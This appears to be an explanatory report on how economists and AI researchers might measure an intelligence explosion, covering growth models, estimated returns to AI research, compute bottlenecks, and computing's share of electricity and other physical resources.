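# Metrics for detecting an intelligence explosion and the physical limits they assume

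## What an intelligence explosion is and what a metric must show

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that help build better ones. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, but it remained speculation for decades because no machine could do useful AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. Economists and AI researchers have therefore begun to ask which measurements would show that an explosion is under way. The candidates include the share of the world's electricity that goes to computing, the growth of economic output, the test scores of AI models, and AI companies' records of their own research.

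### Good's argument and later definitions

The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

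These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. They establish that one machine could build a better one, but not how much better it would be or how long the work would take. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that Good left the repetition implicit, with the first system building a second, the second building a third, and so on. If each step brought only half the improvement of the step before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain, no matter how many steps followed. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers added a premise that partly addresses this problem, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Even then, each further improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists combine the effects of better researchers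 and harder problems in a single ratio, the returns to research effort.

Later writers disagreed about what explodes. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the wording of 28 publications, beginning with Good's. Some set a threshold for economic growth. The economist William Nordhaus set it at 20% a year, and Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and growth, set it at 30% a year for world output. Others set a threshold for AI progress. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote in 2025 of several years of AI progress compressed into one through software advances alone.

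The related term "recursive self-improvement", for AI systems that build better AI systems, which then do the same, is used less consistently. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to AI that works without humans. Its researchers replaced the term with "self-sustaining acceleration" for technical purposes.

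Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition is the most useful for measurement because it specifies a quantity (AI progress), a change in its pace, and a cause. It is still loose, and they acknowledge in an endnote that a precise operational version "is tricky and remains an area for future work".

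The definition is loose partly because it sets no minimum duration. At ten times the pace of 2026, a one-month burst would deliver ten months of progress, and a one-year burst would deliver a decade's worth. Most people would call only the longer burst an explosion.

AI progress has no natural unit. AI systems can improve by doing the same work with less computation or by doing work that no earlier system could do, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh the two. Ord argues that models which track only efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion", in which a fixed stock of chips runs more and more copies of an equally clever researcher. The difference between efficiency and capability matters if adding researchers cannot make up for a lack of talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls it implausible that any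 number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and code, which yield better AI systems on the same hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI systems design chips that each perform more computation. In the chip production loop, AI systems and the robots they control build more chip factories and the machinery inside them, so the number of chips grows.

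The loops run at very different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas hardware improvements usually take years because of manufacturing and construction. Chips with a new design have to be made and installed in a data centre before they can help with research. Adding production capacity takes even longer because it requires building a factory first. Software improvements can also be slow, since training a leading model can take three months or more.

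Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the loops to distinguish three kinds of explosion. A software intelligence explosion runs on the software loop alone, with the stock of hardware roughly fixed. An AI-technology explosion adds better chip designs. A full-stack explosion also adds chip production, and so involves mining, construction and power supply. Chan and colleagues focus on the software kind because AI is improving quickly at software research and the loop is short.

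Ord calls the time needed to go once around a loop the "generation time", and shows that it limits how explosive growth can become. Some growth models predict infinite capability at a finite date, which their users read as the point where the model stops applying. Such a curve requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled a fixed delay of three months between finding an improvement and using it in research. With this delay, capability no longer became infinite at a finite date, but it still grew faster than any exponential, with its logarithm doubling about every 6.4 months.

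### Units

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude.

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company finds methods that match its earlier model's performance with a quarter of the operations, a new training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old methods. Two figures for effective compute may not be comparable if they use different baselines or count different kinds of computation. Tadepalli counts the computation that runs AI systems as researchers and expresses it in human-researcher equivalents, while other authors count the computation that trains new models.

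Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. It is convenient to track because it stays constant in exponential growth and shrinks when growth is faster than exponential, but it becomes ambiguous once the growth rate rises. Li and colleagues start one model at a growth rate that would double software quality in 4.5 months if it held steady. Because the rate rises, the first doubling actually takes 3.94 months. If the 4.5 months instead describe the actual first doubling, the model reaches infinity at 19 months rather than 16.65.

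### Level, growth rate, acceleration and cause

A metric may track a quantity's level, its growth rate, whether that rate is changing, or why the rate is changing. Public discussion often fails to distinguish these. The invented numbers below show an index of AI capability in three scenarios.

| World | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 | Average doubling time in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
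| High level, slow growth | 10,000 | 11,000 | 12,100 | 13,310 | 87 months, 87 months, 87 months |
| Fast exponential growth | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.6 months, 3.6 months, 3.6 months |
| Accelerating growth | 1 | 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 12 months, 4 months, 1 month |

After two years, the accelerating world has the lowest index of the three. Its index grows by a factor of eight during the second year, less than the factor of ten in the exponential world. An observer who ranked the worlds by level or growth rate would therefore pick the wrong one. Only the shrinking doubling time sets the accelerating world apart. In its third year, it makes as much progress as it would have made in twelve years at its first-year pace. The exponential world grows tenfold every year, but its doubling time stays constant.

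Tadepalli turns this into a formal condition for the software case, with the number of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. In the condition, *A* is the level of AI technology and *g* is its proportional growth rate, the increase per unit of time divided by *A*. A software intelligence explosion occurs if progress in *A* keeps raising *g*, which means that d ln *g* / d ln *A* stays above zero, by some margin, as *A* grows without limit. This excludes ordinary exponential growth, where *g* stays constant, and a temporary burst, where *g* rises and then settles. Because no observer will reach that limit, anyone watching the data must guess from a few years of *g* whether the rise will last.

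The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rate of each part is constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that total research effort will surge because AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. If human research starts at 100 units and grows by 4% a year, while AI research starts at one unit and grows tenfold each year, the total grows by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than 400% in the third. Science as a whole might well speed up enormously in such a world, but the rising total would not be evidence that AI was accelerating its own development, because AI research grows at the same rate every year.

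The table does not show what caused the acceleration. The accelerating world's figures fit AI systems that improve their successors, but they fit equally well a group of companies that multiplied their spending on chips each year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a model in which gains amplify themselves only if the boost that better AI gives to research outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. In this model, more computation, money or staff speeds everything up without changing that balance. Rapid growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, which need not begin at any particular level of capability.

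### Four tests for a metric

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask about any proposed metric. Does it change early? Does it respond to all three kinds of explosion? Can it distinguish AI-driven acceleration from the effects of higher spending? Can people outside the AI companies observe it?

Very fast progress may follow soon after a clear signal. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, progress arrives as separate ideas, at a constant average rate under steady exponential growth and at a rising rate under acceleration. The observer sees every idea, knows the starting rate, knows how strong any acceleration would be, and accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction. If each idea improves software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take about 6.6 months to arrive and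 leave about ten months on average before the model reaches infinity. If each idea doubles the quality of software, the observer needs only nine ideas, but they take 17 months to arrive and leave less than two months.

Li and colleagues offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts, and real observers have far less information. The comparison still favours metrics that register many small improvements over those that depend on a few major model releases. It also shows how early a slow institution would have to act. In the version with doubling-sized ideas, a response that takes twelve months to prepare must begin while the expected doubling time is above 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. The model starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, when it is already too late to begin.

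Different kinds of intelligence explosion would show up in different metrics. A software explosion could happen entirely in existing data centres, leaving the numbers of chips, factories and power stations on their old trends. A full-stack explosion would push all of these numbers above trend, and a measure of algorithmic efficiency alone could miss much of it. Effective compute covers both kinds in principle because it multiplies hardware by software, but the software factor is harder to measure.

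Separating AI's contribution from that of money requires estimating what would have happened without the extra money. Chan and colleagues warn that the historical record comes from years in which spending on computation rose rapidly, so progress that looks like better software may be due to more hardware. Researchers can't test this by holding the world's supply of chips fixed, but they can estimate each link in the feedback loop and combine the estimates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) attempted a rough calculation of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They found that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues regard such acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion.

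A few companies hold many of the numbers that such an estimate needs. Developers use new systems internally before releasing them, so research automation could advance far before outsiders noticed. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but Chan and colleagues find the coverage incomplete and uneven, and Tadepalli adds that each developer reports different statistics, with no agreed measure of research automation. Cunningham and colleagues list quantities that companies could measure and feasibly share. Even full access to one company might not be enough. In Burtsev's model, improvements that pass between laboratories can make the whole network self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is, so an auditor who saw only one firm's records could find nothing unusual.

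## What growth models say to look for

Analysts need to know what pattern would indicate an intelligence explosion before they can detect one in AI companies' internal figures. Most take the pattern from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research effort turns into new technology. The equation's predictions depend on a few quantities that nobody has yet measured well.

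### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation for AI software as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour, human or automated. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

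Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *g* = *E*^λ / *A*^β. More labour pushes the growth rate up, and harder problems pull it down. As long as humans do the research, *E* depends mainly on how many people companies hire. Full automation ties *E* to *A*. Suppose *A* measures how cheaply a given AI system runs. Doubling *A* then lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*, and the growth rate becomes

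*g* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

Doubling the total research effort multiplies software quality by 2^*r*. If *r* is 0.5, software quality and the automated workforce each grow by only 41%, which is too little to keep up with the growing difficulty, so progress slows. If *r* is 2, the same doubling quadruples the workforce.

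The step from *A* to *E* is exact only when *A* measures the computation needed to run a system. Existing estimates of *r* instead use training efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a given level. Better training efficiency produces a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues treat the two as equivalent for the calculation and call the assumption potentially questionable.

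### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. It used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with existing estimates of how fast software had improved.

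The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.71. That range includes both a feedback loop that quickly dies out and one that accelerates sharply.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the weaknesses of these data. They had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas borrowed from another, such as a computer vision technique that language models now depend on. They also tried a different method, based on OpenAI's growth after November 2022, when spending on computation rose about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field roughly tripled. With two thirds of the weight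 on computation, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Including academic research, where staff and computation probably grew more slowly, would raise *r* again.

The rapid growth of computing hardware in those years may also have inflated the estimates, because some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) adds that better data may account for most of what researchers counted as algorithmic progress.

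Gains that depended on new hardware would not recur in a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that other gains might still be possible. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and AI researchers confined to fixed hardware might look for different ones.

### Shrinking doubling times

Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would imply after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate rises in proportion to *A*^0.39. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improves training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and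 a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

| Doublings completed | Months needed if each takes 76% as long as the last | Months needed in steady exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 40.5 |

After three doublings, the accelerating world is only three months ahead of the steady one. The two are even harder to tell apart when compared on the same date early in the process. If software quality starts at 1, after six months it is about 2.6 in the accelerating world and 2.5 in the steady one. The gap is about 30% after nine months and reaches a factor of two only after a year, when about five of the 17 months remain.

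Measurement error makes this worse. The third doubling is 1.9 months shorter than the first, but calculating that difference requires dating the starting point and all three doublings. If each date has a typical error of one month, the combined error is about two months, roughly as large as the difference itself.

Actual estimates disagree by more than this. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, doubling every 7.6 months, and another in which it improves tenfold, doubling every 3.6 months. However, the first covers only the main stage of training, and the second covers every stage. An analyst who switched from the slower estimate to the faster one midway through would record a false acceleration twice as large as the real one over the first three doublings.

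The 17 months also depend on the difference between λ and β, which determines the gain in speed per doubling, and not only on their ratio, *r*. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, since it means doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, but they hope the ratio is more reliable than either exponent alone. Halving both exponents leaves *r* at about 1.39, but each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 32 months. An accurate estimate of *r* would therefore still leave the timing of an explosion very uncertain.

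### Faster than exponential, but without an asymptote

If each doubling time kept shrinking by the same fraction, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months and *A* would become infinite. Physical limits would end the growth before then. Ord argues that even growth that approaches such a vertical asymptote is harder to get than the equation suggests.

Part of the problem is the choice of formula. The standard equation makes the speed of improvement proportional to a power of *A*. With any power above 1, even 1.001, *A* becomes infinite at a finite date, so the equation can't describe faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite. Under a different formula, such as d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, *A* grows as the exponential of an exponential. Its doubling time shrinks forever, but *A* is finite on every date. Ord thinks this could happen if each automated researcher became slightly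 more productive as the total number of them grew.

His more important objection concerns the generation time of the feedback loop. The standard equation is continuous, as if every improvement fed back into research at once, but someone has to finish an improvement and put it to use before it can help with the next one. If each round takes a fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the gains per round.

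An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite period. In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they do not produce an asymptote. The gain per round matters much less, because even adding one unit each time is enough if the rounds shrink fast enough.

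In the example with nine doublings, the last four take about three months in total, roughly as long as a single leading training run. If every improvement required a new run, that one run would have to make the software 16 times better. Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model after its main training. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that surrounds it, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

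A falling doubling time is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if that pattern continued, it would never reach a vertical asymptote. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as automation shortens the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time can fall no further, and eventually level off. An observer who began measuring during the fast exponential would find a constant doubling time and might conclude that nothing unusual was happening, even if each year brought a decade of progress at the old pace.

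The apparent shape of growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Any index of AI capability has the same ambiguity. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards an asymptote.

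### Experimental compute as a bottleneck

The equation leaves out the computation that AI researchers need to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds it. In this model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A high elasticity means that more thought, such as better experimental design, can make up for fewer experiments.

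| Elasticity of substitution | Effect of adding AI researchers while experimental compute stays fixed | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Research effort keeps growing with the number of researchers | *r* is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Research effort grows, but more slowly than the number of researchers | *r* multiplied by labour's weight in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Research effort approaches a ceiling | Improvements become easier to find as software gets better |

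The last condition is hard to meet. If improvements became easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. An explosion also looks unlikely in the middle case, because Ho and Whitfill put labour's weight at about a third, which reduces all their central estimates of *r* to below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and they examined how far the companies shifted from staff towards computation. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests easy substitution. They then repeated the analysis, counting experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computation. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the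 models kept growing, and the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is secure. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had only a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. That makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computation differently. They describe this result as similar, but under their own theory an explosion is implausible at 0.89.

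The answer may depend on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If researchers can learn the same things at a thousandth of the scale, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Automated researchers that got better at this extrapolation would gradually ease the bottleneck.

Software progress could accelerate greatly even if a compute bottleneck capped its speed. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A year of progress at the old pace would then take about 12 days. A few months at close to that speed would meet this report's definition of an intelligence explosion.

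### Acceleration before full automation

The standard calculation assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli models the period before that, when humans still do a shrinking share of the tasks. In this model, two kinds of return must both exceed 1. Efficiency returns describe how fast better software expands the supply of automated labour. Capability returns describe how fast AI takes over tasks that would otherwise delay the rest of the work.

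Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability returns (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. In the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% produce an explosion, while none do in the slowest fifth. The model does not cover experimental compute, so the true chance of an explosion could be lower.

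Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in human staff, computing hardware or other outside inputs. Their test multiplies three quantities:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort
- the proportional increase in research effort from more capable AI
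- the increase in AI capability from better algorithms

If the product exceeds 1, an improvement that travels around the loop comes back larger, and progress accelerates.

The calculation uses a growth ratio of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. It uses 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The remaining quantity must then exceed about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

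The available evidence suggests a smaller gain than the test requires. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had quadrupled their output, a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and passing the test would have required more than a ninefold increase.

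This result is sensitive to the growth ratio. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the ratio would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which the reported gain would exceed. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months.

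Passing the test once would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose that training a model takes two steps, each using half of the computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's computation by a factor of 100, the other step still uses as much as before, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

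### Signatures and the data needed to test for them

Each model predicts a different pattern.

| Model | Pattern to look for | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equation with *r* above 1 | Doubling times keep shrinking by a similar fraction while hardware and human staff stay fixed | Software efficiency, measured in the same way every few months, and the amount of human and AI research labour |
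| Standard equation with *r* below 1 | Doubling times grow longer after full automation | The same |
| Shrinking generation time with a floor | Doubling times fall along with the generation time, then settle at a short, constant value | The time from one round of improvement to the next, for each stage of training |
| Compute bottleneck | Progress stops accelerating although AI research labour keeps growing | Compute used for experiments, and tests of whether small-scale results hold at large scale |
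| Self-sustaining acceleration | Each gain in capability raises research output by more than the threshold percentage | Research output with successive AI models, and spending on staff, experiments and AI labour |
| Growth spurt | Some parts of AI development improve very fast, then overall progress slows | Efficiency gains for each part separately |

Much of this information is missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how fast total research effort is growing or, therefore, how much progress each unit of effort produces. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

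Better records would not fully separate the effects of labour and computation, because companies have expanded both together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments that give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computation and compare their progress. Such trials are expensive at the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the human researchers with AI agents or, cheaper still, surveying research managers. The managers would estimate how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or twice both. If they expected little from doubling either one alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would be evidence of a compute bottleneck.

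## The share of physical resources devoted to computation

Most of the tests above need figures that AI companies keep private. Electricity use and data centre construction are easier to observe from outside, which suggests a cruder measure, the fraction of some physical resource that goes to computing. If AI systems were helping to build ever more computers, which then ran ever more AI systems, this computation share should rise.

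### Origins of the idea

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers on what might follow human-level AI, recommends that forecasters track broader "macro-quantities", such as the cost of a FLOP, the efficiency of computing and the economic productivity of AI in a given sector. Its examples do not include the share of resources devoted to computation. The paper treats energy and chips mainly as possible bottlenecks, which would slow AI down if supply failed to keep up with demand. On that reading, a rising share could be a sign that progress is about to slow.

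Hutter, one of the paper's authors, had come closer to the idea 14 years earlier in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he imagined a society of AI systems living inside computers and considered what people outside would observe. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computing hardware. In an outward explosion, the machines turn ever more matter into hardware of the same efficiency. The share of matter or energy devoted to computation would rise in the outward case and could stay flat in the inward one. Hutter thought computing was growing in both ways at the time.

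At first, outsiders could record what the AI systems did and study it in slow motion. Once the systems became too fast to record, Hutter expected that people could still monitor "coarse statistical or thermodynamical properties". Power consumption and waste heat would be natural properties to measure, although he named neither. He doubted that observers would connect such readings with intelligence. From outside, the process might look like a curious physical phenomenon, comparable to a black hole watched from a safe distance.

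The inhabitants might notice even less. If extra computing power sped up every AI system and its surroundings equally, nothing would change for them except that the outside world would seem to slow down. If the extra power instead supported more inhabitants, each would think no faster than before. The society might produce more inventions per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between the size of a group and the intelligence of its decisions.

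He therefore distinguishes a speed explosion, meaning a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. In tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to find, more computing power can make a perfect player faster but not better. The computation share measures resources, so at best it is evidence of a speed explosion.

Hutter considered an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms. If he is right, every intelligence explosion would need additional computing power, which would make hardware measures far more useful. He gives little argument for the claim, though, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models suggests the opposite.

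In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the energy they command. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates how much machine computation each rank could support by multiplying total power, the fraction of it set aside for "cognition", and the number of operations per joule. Sharma does not go on to use the fraction as an alarm for an intelligence explosion.

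### Versions of the share and their current values

The electricity version of this metric has the best data. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or around 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its main projection, which Sharma also uses, is 945 TWh by 2030. That implies growth of about 15% a year and a doubling time of five years. If the world's total electricity use stayed at its 2024 level, the share would reach 3.4%, but total use is growing, so the real figure would be lower.

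| Resource | Numerator | Denominator | Latest figure | Doublings needed to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Electricity used by data centres | World electricity use | About 1.5% (2024) | 6 |
| Primary energy | Electricity used by data centres | World energy supply before conversion | 0.24% (2024) | 9 |
| Sunlight | Electricity used by data centres | Solar energy reaching Earth | About 0.00002% (2024) | 22 |
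| Mass | Mass of all computers | Mass of the Earth | No standard estimate; far below a trillionth | More than 40 |
| Chip-making capacity | Capacity used for AI chips | All chip-making capacity | No standard estimate | Depends on the starting share |

Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before power stations convert it. Sharma divides data-centre electricity by the world's primary energy, about 620 exajoules in 2024, and gets 0.24%. This understates the fuel that data centres require, because power stations lose much of their fuel's energy as heat. At 40% efficiency, the share would be about 0.6%. Sharma also reads the IEA projection as implying a share of 0.5% to 1% by 2030. By Sharma's method, the projected 945 TWh gives a share near the bottom of that range, and reaching the top would take almost twice as much electricity.

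Measuring computing's energy use as a share of incoming sunlight is useful mainly as a reminder that the result depends on the chosen denominator. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that people use only around 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth. Computing's energy use could grow a millionfold and still be less than a quarter of that incoming energy.

The share of mass devoted to computation would correspond most directly to Hutter's outward explosion. But it would be nearly useless for many years, because a billion tonnes of computers would be less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass. Computing's share of a smaller total, such as the annual production of copper or refined silicon, would show growth sooner.

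Chip-making capacity should respond before any of the others, because companies have to make chips before they can plug them in. An analyst could measure the share of silicon wafers that become AI chips, counting either all wafers or only those made with the most advanced processes. If AI chips already took a quarter of advanced capacity, two doublings would bring that share to 100%, while the share of all wafers could keep rising.

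Some announced plans would substantially raise computation's share of physical resources within a few years. In March 2026 Elon Musk announced Terafab, a venture of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI that aims to produce more than one terawatt of AI computing capacity per year. One year's output, running continuously, would use about 8,800 TWh a year, nearly a third of the world's electricity in 2024. According to Sharma, construction had not yet begun.

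### One factor out of four

Sharma's formula covers hardware. Adding the efficiency of algorithms gives effective compute:

effective compute per second = share × total power × operations per joule × algorithmic efficiency

In 2024 the world used electricity at an average rate of about 3.2 terawatts, and data centres accounted for 1.5% of that, or 47 gigawatts. Sharma assumes that real AI workloads in 2026 perform about 10¹² FLOP per joule. If every data centre ran only AI, together they would perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP per second on 47 gigawatts, before any adjustment for better algorithms.

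Because the four factors multiply, their growth rates add (exactly, if the rates are continuous):

growth of effective compute = growth of share + growth of total power + growth of operations per joule + growth of algorithmic efficiency

The share supplies one of these terms. A constant share contributes zero, however fast the others grow.

Recent figures suggest that the missing terms are large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold improvement in computing per dollar, a 2.5-fold increase in investment and a threefold improvement in algorithms, then round down. The algorithmic term maps directly onto the formula, but the hardware terms do not, because they are measured in money instead of energy. Algorithmic progress does not have to show up in electricity use, yet it accounts for about 45% of the growth on a logarithmic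 scale. That share would rise to 58% under a newer estimate they cite, which puts algorithmic progress at sixfold.

Operations per joule can make just as much difference. Sharma extrapolates the largest training runs at 3.5-fold growth a year, which gives about 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP for a single run in 2035. At the efficiency assumed for 2026, that run would use some 6,700 TWh, about a quarter of the world's electricity in 2024. With hardware 100 times as efficient, it would use about a quarter of one per cent. The same growth in computation could therefore greatly increase computing's share of electricity or have an effect too small to detect easily.

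### A flat share in an explosion, a rising share without one

Suppose a software intelligence explosion follows the path in the previous section, with nine doublings of software quality in 17 months, and nobody adds chips or power stations. Effective compute rises 512-fold, but the share stays at 1.5%.

Suppose investors expect AI to be profitable and pay construction firms to double the capacity of the world's data centres. The chips, the algorithms and the world's total electricity supply stay the same. The share doubles to 3% and effective compute also doubles, although AI has contributed nothing to its own improvement.

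| Scenario | Share | Total power | Operations per joule | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 512 | × 512 |
| Building boom | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Industrial explosion with balanced growth | × 1 | × 10 | × 1 | × 1 | × 10 |

An observer who relied on the share would raise the alarm in the second scenario and miss the first. Better chips need not raise the share either, because the hardware gains in the AI-technology explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe could appear entirely in operations per joule.

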